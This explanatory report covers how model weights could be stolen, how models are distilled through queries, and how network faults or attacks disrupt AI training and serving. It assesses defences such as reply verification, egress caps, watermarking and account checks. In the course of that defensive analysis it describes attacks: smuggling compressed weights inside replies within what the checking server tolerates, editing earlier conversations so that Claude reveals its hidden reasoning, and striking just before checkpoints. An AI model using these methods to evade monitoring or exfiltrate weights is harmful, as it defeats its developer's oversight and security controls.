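The main result is that the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points when compressed to 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.014% of the model's original training text. The same training applied to random weights produced a model that scored no better than guessing, so the ability came from the compressed weights.

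The damage was larger when measured by the model's perplexity on ordinary web text, which rose from about 27 to 40. The 7-billion-parameter model did much worse on the exam, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. It had only 50 million tokens of repair training, so the two models aren't directly comparable, but the result is hardly evidence that larger models are easier to steal.

Brown and colleagues nevertheless think they may be. When they compressed Llama-3-70B 160-fold, the restored weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they did not run the restored model, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. The paper's claim of up to 100-fold compression with little loss relies on this kind of extrapolation. When they compressed and retrained some other small models, the models' predictions got steadily worse as compression increased. They call even the 32-fold compression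 in their time estimates extreme, though they say they still get "nontrivial performance" at that level.

The largest compression factors may also overstate the savings, because they are measured from 16 bits per weight and developers now often release models in a more compact form. Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. If the method worked as well on Kimi K3 as on the smallest model, it would shrink them to about 0.4 terabytes, only a 3.5-fold reduction.

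A developer can't do much to stop a thief from compressing the weights. Brown and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress, but this raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10%. They also examined a defence in which the operator regularly rearranges the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. They found an easy way to recover one layer, but recovering a whole model was much harder.

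### Checking replies against the model

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, try to reduce s, the share of each reply that a thief can use. The server chooses each word using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so another machine with the same model, prompt and seed should produce almost exactly the same reply. If a thief alters the reply to carry stolen data, it will differ from the expected one.

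Their system has four steps:

1. A gateway records every prompt, reply and seed.
2. A separate, well-protected server picks some of the replies at random and runs the same model on them.
3. This server scores how plausible each token is, given the seed.
4. The security team investigates when too many tokens from one user or machine look implausible.

Checking a reply is faster than generating it, typically by 3 to 10 times according to Rinberg and colleagues, because the checking server can process the whole reply at once. The server can also check just a random sample of replies. If 1% of replies carry stolen data, a random sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100 of them. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages, so the sample would be about 0.0025% of a day's messages.

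The replies don't always match, even when nobody has tampered with them. Computers can round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are, and this occasionally changes a token. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, and the replies diverged at about 5% of the points where they could have. With Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, the figure was 0.2%.

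The checking server has to tolerate these differences, so a careful thief could use them to send a very small amount of data without being caught. If the server would accept any of A tokens at some point in the reply, the thief's choice among them can carry at most log₂ A bits, which is one bit for two acceptable tokens and zero for one. Without the check, the thief could pick any token in the vocabulary and send about 16 bits per token.

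Rinberg and colleagues measured this on four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the usable share fell below 0.5%. This is an upper limit calculated from honest replies, so a real thief would probably manage less with the same prompts. But a thief could look for prompts that produce more variation. The tests also left out speculative decoding, and some versions of it would let the thief smuggle out more data.

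The paper's abstract puts the system's false alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1 in 100 tokens, but the introduction puts it at 10⁻²%, or 1 in 10,000. If false alarms are spread evenly, a rate of 1 in 100 would flag at least one token in 99% of honest 500-token replies, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so in 5% of them. The paper's graphs show the rate in per cent, so the lower figure is probably intended. Even at that rate, a company would have to look for patterns across many replies rather than react to every flagged token.

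The traffic figure contains a similar slip. Rinberg and colleagues say that a 1-terabyte model would take about a day to steal from a service with "1000Gb" of traffic a day. "Gb" literally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take eight days. They evidently mean 1,000 gigabytes, since they assume a terabyte a day elsewhere.

### Putting the figures together

Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, the service sends 1 terabyte a day, and the operator has a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day. For the worst case, suppose also that the thief controls all the outgoing replies and the accounts that receive them.

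| Situation | Days needed | Thief's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No checking, no compression | 1 | 99% |
| Checking limits the usable share to 0.5% | 200 | 13% |
| The same, with 16-fold compression | 12.5 | 88% |
| The same, with 3.5-fold compression (weights already at four bits) | 57.5 | 56% |

Checking makes the theft 200 times slower, but 16-fold compression undoes most of that slowdown. The thief's chance of success depends just as much on p, the operator's chance of noticing the theft each day. If p were 10%, the thief's chance in the third row would fall from 88% to 27%. No laboratory appears to have published a measured value for p, so the table is more useful for comparing defences than for predicting whether a theft would succeed.

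The 200-fold figure is also too high, because it assumes that a thief could fill every reply with stolen data if there were no checks. Even simple filters would detect replies full of meaningless text. If the thief could use only 10% of each reply before the checks were added, as Brown and colleagues assume, reducing that to 0.5% would make the theft about 20 times slower.

Limits on outbound data must leave room for busy periods. If the service in the table had a cap of 3 terabytes a day, a thief who took over the whole connection could send the uncompressed weights in eight hours. Customers would stop getting replies, so the operator would soon notice a problem, but would have only those eight hours to react. A thief with access to many servers could also send a small part of the weights from each. The operator therefore needs a cap on the data centre's total traffic as well as on each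 server's, and an automatic way to cut the connection.

The developer may release a better model during a theft that takes 200 days, and Rinberg and colleagues point out that a leak over months or years may be worth little by the time it is complete. This reduces the risk from commercial rivals more than the risk from someone who wants a model without safeguards, since an older model could still be dangerous.

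### Making the replies smaller

A company could set a lower cap on outbound data if it compressed its replies. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. A language model can compress text very well because it is good at predicting the next token, and only tokens it predicts poorly take up much space. On real chatbot conversations, a small model with extra training on each topic reduced replies to about a tenth of their size without losing anything. The receiving machine needs the same small model and must reproduce its calculations exactly, or the text can turn into nonsense. The company would probably decompress the replies on its own servers outside the guarded area.

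In the example above, this would allow a cap of 100 gigabytes a day instead of 1 terabyte. If nobody checked the replies, a thief would then need 10 days instead of one. But it would help little if a working system checked the replies, because that already limits the thief to about 5 gigabytes a day. Shorter replies would help in both cases because they contain fewer tokens. When Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues asked a model to rewrite its solutions to competition maths problems as briefly as possible, the compressed size roughly halved.

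Their most extreme proposal is to limit the strongest model to yes-or-no answers. A weaker model attempts the user's problem, sends the strong model 10 questions about that attempt, and then writes the final reply. The strong model outputs only 10 bits per problem, so stealing terabytes of weights through its answers would be impractical.

But the quality of the replies is a serious problem. The researchers tested Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 as the weaker model and Opus 4.5 as the stronger one, on problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not. After the 10 answers, Haiku solved 23% of the school maths problems and 8% of those from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. When Haiku answered its own questions, it solved 19% and 6.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from Haiku checking its own work, and customers would lose most of what they pay for in a stronger model.

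### Other ways out

All these calculations assume that the weights can leave only in replies to users. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues list several other routes. A developer with valid credentials could copy a checkpoint to outside storage. A thief could steal an encrypted backup from a less guarded location, and would then need only the key from the main system. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so no practical egress limit would keep it from getting out.

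Some legitimate transfers are as large as a theft of the weights would be. Developers move weights between sites during training and when they start new servers, so they can't set a low cap on those connections. They have to control where the data can go and who can approve these transfers.

Thieves may not need the operator's internet connection. Jain and colleagues warn about threats in rented data centres from other customers' machines, accelerators on the same scale-up network, and people who can attach recording equipment to a server. They cite Hermes, an earlier attack that rebuilt neural networks exactly from recorded traffic on a server's internal PCIe connections. Confidential computing encrypts that traffic, but it only restricts access to the accelerator's memory without encrypting the contents, so someone with physical access and enough skill might still be able to read the weights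 there.

The checking system depends on the thief being unable to alter the logs, choose the seeds, predict which replies the server will check, or take over the checking server. A thief who has already broken into the company may be able to do some of these things, so Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest isolating the checking server and letting it send out little more than its verdicts. They also suggest requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request, and verifying the identity of heavy users to make it harder to collect thousands of accounts.

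### Tracing a stolen copy

A developer can also mark the weights to trace a stolen copy to its source. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit record in one layer of a model, giving the time and the server. Adding it took a tenth of a second, so an operator could mark each server's copy differently. They consider this the most attractive of the three defences they tested, because it takes little computation and they could still read the full record after further training.

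That test used only 1.2 million tokens of further training, whereas repairing the compressed Qwen2-1.5B took a billion. Brown and colleagues also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, and heavy compression might damage it too. Even a mark that survived would not prevent a theft, and the developer would need to obtain the stolen weights to read it. That would be easy if a criminal group published the model, but not if a government kept it secret.

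### What laboratories say they have deployed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes egress limits that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called them "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. In a shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company says it expects the limits to become low enough to make it very difficult to take the weights before anyone notices. It has not said what the limits are, so outsiders can't put them into the formula. Anthropic says a side benefit of setting them up was that it had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

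The same 2025 report describes protections against insiders. An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. But the report puts sophisticated insiders and state attackers that specifically target the company outside the scope of these protections.

That had not changed by August 2026, according to the rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Egress limits were one of ten controls on Anthropic's list. The company blacked out its caveats about six of the controls without identifying which six, so readers can't tell whether the egress limits had known gaps. Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet stop the most capable state attackers. It also expected thieves to become more interested in the weights as it closed off other ways of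 copying its models, such as training a rival model on their answers.

OpenAI has described its measures in less detail. In July 2025 SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company's internal systems now blocked internet connections by default and that it had disconnected some of its infrastructure altogether. Dataconomy's *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (2025), which relies on a Financial Times report, says that every external connection needs explicit approval. Unlike Anthropic's caps on how much data can leave, these measures limit where it can go. A thief using an approved connection, such as the one that carries replies to customers, would be constrained only by any volume limits OpenAI sets on it.

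Neither company appears to have said publicly that it checks replies the way Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose, although one of the paper's authors works at Anthropic. Both also run models on other companies' hardware. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical essay, argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. In its 2025 report, Anthropic requires its hosting partners to have equivalent controls, including access approval and protection against insiders, but it does not list egress limits among them.

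## Can a model be copied just by asking it questions?

An ordinary customer can't download a model by sending it prompts, but can use its answers to teach another model some of the same abilities. This is called distillation. It requires no break-in, and caps on outbound data don't stop it because the service sells those answers. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

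### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. Someone with only a customer's access can distil a model in four steps:

1. Write many prompts that call for the wanted ability, such as fixing faulty code.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its replies.
3. Discard the replies that are wrong or badly written.
4. Train the student to produce the remaining replies when it sees the same prompts.

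The last step is ordinary training. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's reply y for the prompt x. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which the students learned from 4,000 replies without access to the teacher's weights, gradients or training data.

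A teacher model can also provide the scores that reinforcement learning needs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which would produce such scores. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, because this shows a student model how to reach an answer.

### Abilities without the weights

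Distillation produces a new model that imitates the teacher on the kinds of prompts the copier chose. Unlike a copy made by stealing the weights, this model has its own weights and often its own design. It may also lack the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep protections against uses such as developing biological weapons.

Researchers have used queries to recover exact weights, but only for a small part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. That layer multiplies a list of h numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. Every set of scores is therefore a combination of the matrix's h columns. Someone who collects more than h sets can work out h and then the matrix, apart from an unknown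 linear transformation.

The attack relied on features that revealed information about the scores, and OpenAI and Google have since restricted those features. The last layer is also a small share of a large model. In the earlier example with 70 billion parameters and lists of 8,192 numbers, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would give the last layer about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total.

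### The accusations

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of exchanges, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

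The companies allegedly sent requests through the developers' own interfaces, cloud platforms and resellers that hide the customer's identity, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Teams of their engineers also shared premium subscriptions to save money. They checked the replies for signs that a provider had deliberately made them worse.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Distilled text can't make up most of the training data, since even 10 billion tokens is less than 1% of the 1.1 trillion used to train Covenant-72B. The claim is more plausible for the later stages of training, where a small amount of good material can make a large difference.

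Some of the details are unreliable. The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but R1 came out in January 2025, before most of those models existed. Later versions of V3 may account for some of the entries, but two of the listed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period.

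Developers had made similar accusations earlier. In February 2026, Anthropic said three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress that month, and Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, according to Fox News.

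The largest campaign Anthropic had found by June was Alibaba's. In a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic sells a competing product and uses these cases to argue for controls on chip exports, so it has reasons to emphasise the threat. However, it says it traced some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, which is more specific than a general suspicion.

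### How the accused replied

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond publicly to Anthropic's February accusations at first, according to TechInformed, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June. In July, Kimi's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied rumours that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from other models and attributed its performance to original changes in its design.

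Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3. In a post quoted in Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days. Xia left out Fable 5's first release, from 9 to 12 June. Even counting that release, the dates make it very unlikely that Fable's answers shaped most of K3's training, but they don't rule out a final round of training on those answers, which can take days instead of months. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers also said the claim lacked evidence.

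China's commerce ministry rejected the September warning. It called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to the state newspaper article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

### Is it illegal?

Distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about using someone else's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, so a company that does this may be breaking a contract. It is unsettled whether this is also theft of intellectual property.

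Distillation is not illegal, according to the Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). US officials told Chinese regulators in July that some of the activity could amount to theft, and the regulators said they were open to acting if it did. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation. A bill against model theft was still a proposal in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

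Critics also see a double standard, because American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking. Fortune (2026) pointed to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Using pirated books and breaking a service's terms raise different legal questions, but the comparison makes it harder for developers to argue that training on someone else's work is wrong in itself.

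### How much ability does the student gain?

Controlled experiments show that a student model can improve a lot on some tasks and very little on others. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports tests in which a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned from worked solutions by three commercial models.

| What the student learned from | Score on school maths (GSM8K) | Score on harder maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
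| No extra training | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash's solutions | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's solutions | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's solutions | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Worked solutions greatly improved the student model's scores on school maths, but on harder problems they added at most five points over training on questions and answers alone. The student's starting scores were so low that it probably wasn't answering in the expected format, so part of the improvement may come from learning that format.

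*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a version of GPT-5.2 as the teacher for a student model, Qwen3-4B. The best method raised the student's scores by 21 to 41 percentage points on four maths contests, but by less than two points on tests of science, health questions and following instructions. Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode was switched off, so the teacher may partly have brought out an ability the student already had.

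These students are much smaller than Kimi K3, and no published experiment appears to have trained a frontier model with and without a rival's answers. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, data and model design. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive critical of K3, reportedly conceded that distillation could not explain its performance. The experiments fit the more modest view that distillation is a cheap way to improve particular skills in a model that its developer still has to build.

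### Why blocking the traffic is difficult

A firewall can reject unauthorized connections, but a distillation request comes from a customer with a working account. Each request contains an ordinary question and receives an ordinary answer, so any one of them could be legitimate.

The volume doesn't stand out either. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, or only about 26 for each of its 25,000 accounts. If each reply were 10 kilobytes, the campaign would have received 6.4 gigabytes a day, which is 0.6% of the traffic on a service that sends a terabyte a day.

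Blocking Chinese network addresses has limited effect because intermediaries called "transfer stations" forward requests from addresses outside China. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

### What providers do instead

Providers can make it harder to open accounts. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers often exploited. But Lawfare describes a grey market whose suppliers provide foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and sometimes travel to poorer countries to recruit people to complete checks in person. Ordinary Chinese users who want American models also buy from this market, so it would probably survive even if AI companies stopped using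 it.

Looking for patterns across accounts is more promising. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company.

Honest users can show some of the same signs. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector flags 90% of the distillers' accounts and 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 accounts belonging to distillers and 99,750 belonging to honest customers. The provider would need further evidence, such as links between accounts, before banning anyone.

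Another option is to return less information. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning before sending it to customers' software, which sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers found they could get Claude to reveal the reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that rejects the request if the earlier conversation has changed. On Anthropic's newest models, the reasoning can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account, so distillers can't easily move saved conversations to a new account after a ban.

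This check also affects honest developers, who may have to rewrite programs that shorten old messages to save space or change an agent's tools partway through a task. They can drop the reasoning instead, but then the model may produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Hiding reasoning also doesn't completely stop distillation. In *The Distillation Game*, student models still learned from summaries, though less than from the full solutions.

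Providers can also give suspected distillers less useful training material. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested a method that produces good reasoning and then rewrites it to make it worse for training. Student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did worse after training on the rewritten reasoning. Telling the teacher model to write unhelpful reasoning in one step had almost no effect.

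The agencies recommend subtle changes like these for suspected distillers, but a customer flagged by mistake might get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic was more open about its response to distillation when it released Fable 5 in June. It sent suspicious requests to a weaker model and told the user (*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, 2026). It hid a separate safeguard, aimed at requests about developing frontier AI, but made it visible within days after users complained. In an apology quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic called hiding safeguards "the wrong tradeoff", although it said hidden ones could be narrower and produce few false alarms, whereas people can probe visible ones for weaknesses.

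Sharing information helps because a campaign spread over several companies may look small to each of them. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud companies and authorities, and says partners confirmed some of its findings. The White House also plans to share what it knows, according to ASIS International. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the government's plan will worry Chinese developers much.

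Some evidence suggests that the companies' own defences are working. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), someone familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said that new US limits on overseas computing power could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

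## How can a network fault or attack stop training or service?

Stopping a model is easier than stealing it, because a thief has to move terabytes of data unnoticed, while an attacker may only have to disconnect one server to halt a training run. Accidents regularly halt runs this way, so operators' records of ordinary failures are the best available guide to how much damage an attack could do.

### Why one failed link can stop a whole run

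In synchronous training, the replicas wait for one another at every update, so training runs only as fast as the slowest machine. If one server loses its connection during an all-reduce, the others can't finish the exchange. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *R2CC* that NCCL has long treated any network error as fatal, so the program crashes and the whole job has to restart from its last checkpoint.

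Sometimes a training job hangs without an error message. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that NCCL, Nvidia's GPU communication library, then times out only after 30 or 60 minutes. On 10,000 GPUs, a 30-minute wait wastes 5,000 GPU-hours.

Large clusters have so many links that some are bound to fail. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the first failure would probably come within half an hour, even if each link between a network card and its switch failed only once in five years.

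### How often does the network fail?

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Network switches and cables caused 35 of them. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. The Llama 3 figure works out at 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server, so individual servers had become more reliable. But the newer job used twice as many servers and was still interrupted about every two and a half hours.

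Salpekar and colleagues give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Scaling up the rate from the smaller job would give one every 50 minutes. The larger cluster spans several buildings, which may make it less reliable, or the two figures may count different things.

Operators differ more on what share of failures the network causes. The figures below for Alibaba and Microsoft's Azure are from *SHIFT* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which collected them from other reports.

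| Cluster | Failures attributed to the network | Related failures |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 GPUs | 8.4% (switches and cables) | 1.7% network cards |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 5.3% (switches and cables) | 9.0% communication timeouts |
| ByteDance, 778,135 jobs of all sizes | 2.9% (InfiniBand errors) | 9.9% hangs |
| Alibaba | 15.8% (network cards and optical parts) | |
| Azure, InfiniBand clusters | 8.3% | |

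Much of the variation comes from how operators count network failures. Some include faults in network cards and others don't, and a timeout shows that an exchange didn't finish but not why. Clusters also differ. Zhang and colleagues found that link failures were the most common type of failure in one cluster over ten months of 2025, ahead of GPU faults.

Among ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, engineers traced 21 of 26 hangs in one month to infrastructure and the other five to users' code. One cause of hangs was a fault in the central software that manages InfiniBand switches. An intruder who took over that software could presumably disrupt many links at once.

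### Links that slow down without failing

A faulty link may keep working at reduced speed, which is harder to notice than a complete failure. Ferrero and colleagues cite a study in which slowdowns caused by congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. Hardware faults can last much longer.

Suppose a server sends 245 gigabytes of gradients through eight 400-gigabit ports, as in the earlier example, and one port drops to 12% of its normal speed. The other seven finish in 0.6 seconds, but the slow port needs about 5 seconds for its share. Every replica has to wait for the slow port unless the software moves some of its traffic to other ports.

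Ferrero and colleagues built a library that measures the speed of ordinary training traffic. When a link stays slow, the library calculates a new route for the data and switches to it in about 12 milliseconds. In simulations of large models, this made training up to five times faster than keeping the original routes. The test on real hardware used only eight GPUs in two servers.

An attacker might prefer a slowdown to a complete failure because a slowdown is harder to detect. The forged congestion warnings that Taranov and colleagues demonstrated could slow a connection to almost nothing without producing the error that a broken cable would.

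### How much time do failures waste?

Checkpoints limit how much work a failure destroys, but saving them also takes time. Suppose each save pauses training for C minutes, failures come every F minutes on average, and the program saves every T minutes. Saving uses a share C/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which costs another T/(2F). The total share lost is:

C/T + T/(2F)

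The loss is smallest when T = √(2CF), where it equals √(2C/F). If a save takes 2 minutes and failures come every 180 minutes, the best interval is 27 minutes and the run loses about 15% of its time. An attacker who halved F to 90 minutes would raise the loss to about 21%, even if the operator saved every 19 minutes in response.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to restart. In Lablup's cluster, loading the checkpoint and training data took 33 minutes on average. With a failure every 180 minutes, restarts would waste another 18% of the time, more than saving checkpoints and redoing lost work combined. With a failure every 90 minutes, restarts would waste 37%, bringing the total loss to about 58%. An operator worried about repeated attacks therefore has more to gain from faster restarts than from optimizing the checkpoint interval.

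Lablup's own cluster failed much less often, about once every 56 hours. Each save took about 18 seconds, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. For most of the run the actual interval was 134 minutes, which raised the share of time lost from 1.3% to 2.2%, not counting restarts.

The formula also assumes that failures come at random. Checkpoints appear as regular spikes in traffic on the storage network, so an intruder who could see them might attack just before each save and destroy all the work since the last one. In the example with a 27-minute interval and 180 minutes between failures, the loss would rise from 15% to 22%. Saving at irregular times would make such an attack harder.

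Restarts can fail too. Lablup's software automatically retried failed jobs about every 11 minutes, but only 4 of 12 series of retries succeeded. The cluster had 63 servers and its main job needed 60, so an attacker who kept four out of action could have prevented the job from restarting at full size.

### Keeping a run going

At 100,000 GPUs, restarting everything after each failure is too slow. Salpekar and colleagues say recovery takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) for training. Reconnecting the GPUs alone takes about 200 seconds at that scale, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs.

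Their solution is to restart only the failed replica while the others continue. The recovering replica copies the current weights from healthy GPUs and contributes a gradient of zero until it has caught up. This cut the pause to 3 minutes in a test on 98,000 GPUs and would raise the share of time spent on useful training to 80%. The effect on model quality seems small, but the researchers extrapolated that from experiments on 256 GPUs.

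Many network failures don't require restarting even one replica, because the GPUs still work. Servers usually have several network cards, so software can move traffic from a broken card to a healthy one. But a sender whose message times out can't tell whether the message or only the reply was lost. If it sends the message again through another card, the receiver may carry out the same instruction twice.

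Lin and colleagues proved that no system using ordinary RDMA cards can always avoid this problem without making extra copies of the data. Their software, SHIFT, relies on the fact that training mostly writes large blocks of data and then sends a notice that they are complete. Writing a block twice is harmless if the notice hasn't yet reached the receiver.

To test SHIFT, researchers disabled a network card while training a small GPT-2 model on two servers. Restarting from a checkpoint delayed training by 919 seconds, mostly spent repeating lost work. With SHIFT, the delay was 37 seconds when the backup card was busy and zero when it was idle. SHIFT doesn't work with NCCL's low-latency methods, which combine data and notification in one message. Lin and colleagues say large training jobs rarely use these methods, while Wang and colleagues consider turning them off a real loss of performance.

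R2CC supports the low-latency methods and spreads traffic over all the remaining network cards instead of sending it through one backup. With one of a server's eight network cards disabled, training slowed by less than 1.1% and serving by less than 3%. Wang and colleagues tested R2CC on four servers and simulated larger clusters of up to 1,024 GPUs. NCCL has since gained a way to switch network cards, though Wang and colleagues say it doesn't rebalance the traffic.

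The strongest evidence from a working cluster comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose modified library cut the GPU time lost to link failures by nearly 90% in a cluster of 24,000 GPUs. The library waits about 10 seconds before switching network cards because about half of brief link failures clear up within seconds.

Newer networks can route around a fault much faster. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes an OpenAI training run on 50,000 GPUs in which a faulty optical part in a switch repeatedly disconnected four links. Training slowed by about 25% for a minute, then returned to full speed. The network's operators have seen many such faults and say very few stop a job, so they give repairs a low priority. But a fault in the optical part on a server's network card still breaks all that card's connections.

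The network needs to react quickly to a failure because the other machines are waiting. In a simulation of 256,000 servers, *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) found that a collective operation took 53% longer if the network needed 100 milliseconds to react to a failed server link, and 260% longer if it needed 300 milliseconds. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this result because it sells equipment meant to react faster.

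*OPTINIC* (Warraich, Imran and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network card that stops waiting for missing data after a time limit. In the paper's tests, models stayed about as accurate with up to 5% of the data missing. An attacker who could choose which packets to drop might do more harm than ordinary losses.

These methods should also help against a crude attack, such as unplugging a cable. They help much less against an intruder with administrator rights, who can disable all of a server's network cards or repeat the attack after each recovery. The operator then has to find and remove the compromised machine. A tool from Salpekar and colleagues could help with this, as it correctly identified the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures.

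### Overloading a model service

A service that answers users has to accept requests from strangers, which exposes it to distributed denial-of-service attacks. In these attacks, many machines, often infected with malware, send so much traffic that genuine users can't get through. OpenAI attributed intermittent ChatGPT outages on 8 November 2023 to traffic that looked like such an attack.

In January 2025, DeepSeek restricted new registrations for its language model service, citing "large-scale malicious attacks". Its app had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart. Existing users could still log in. The security group QiAnXin XLab later described attacks throughout the month, with two networks of infected machines joining on 30 January. DeepSeek gave few details, and the rush of new users would have strained its service anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the disruption the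 attackers caused.

An attacker can also send fewer requests that each use more computing resources. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, 27 prompts of 32,768 tokens each, about 4 megabytes of text in total, would fill all 288 gigabytes of a Rubin GPU's memory with KV cache. Newer model designs need less cache, but the attacker can also ask for very long answers.

A filter that detects only heavy traffic would miss an attack that sends few requests but uses many tokens. The gateway has to count tokens instead of requests and limit how many each account can use. Charging for tokens also discourages attackers, unless they use stolen keys or free accounts.

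Guo and Tomlinson point out that a flood could also interrupt training that depends on live data. For example, a fraud-detection system that continually learns from new transactions would fall behind if the data stopped arriving. This matters less for most language models, which train mainly on text the developer has already collected.

### Outages without an attacker

Some of the most disruptive outages have been accidents, often at a company that many AI services share.

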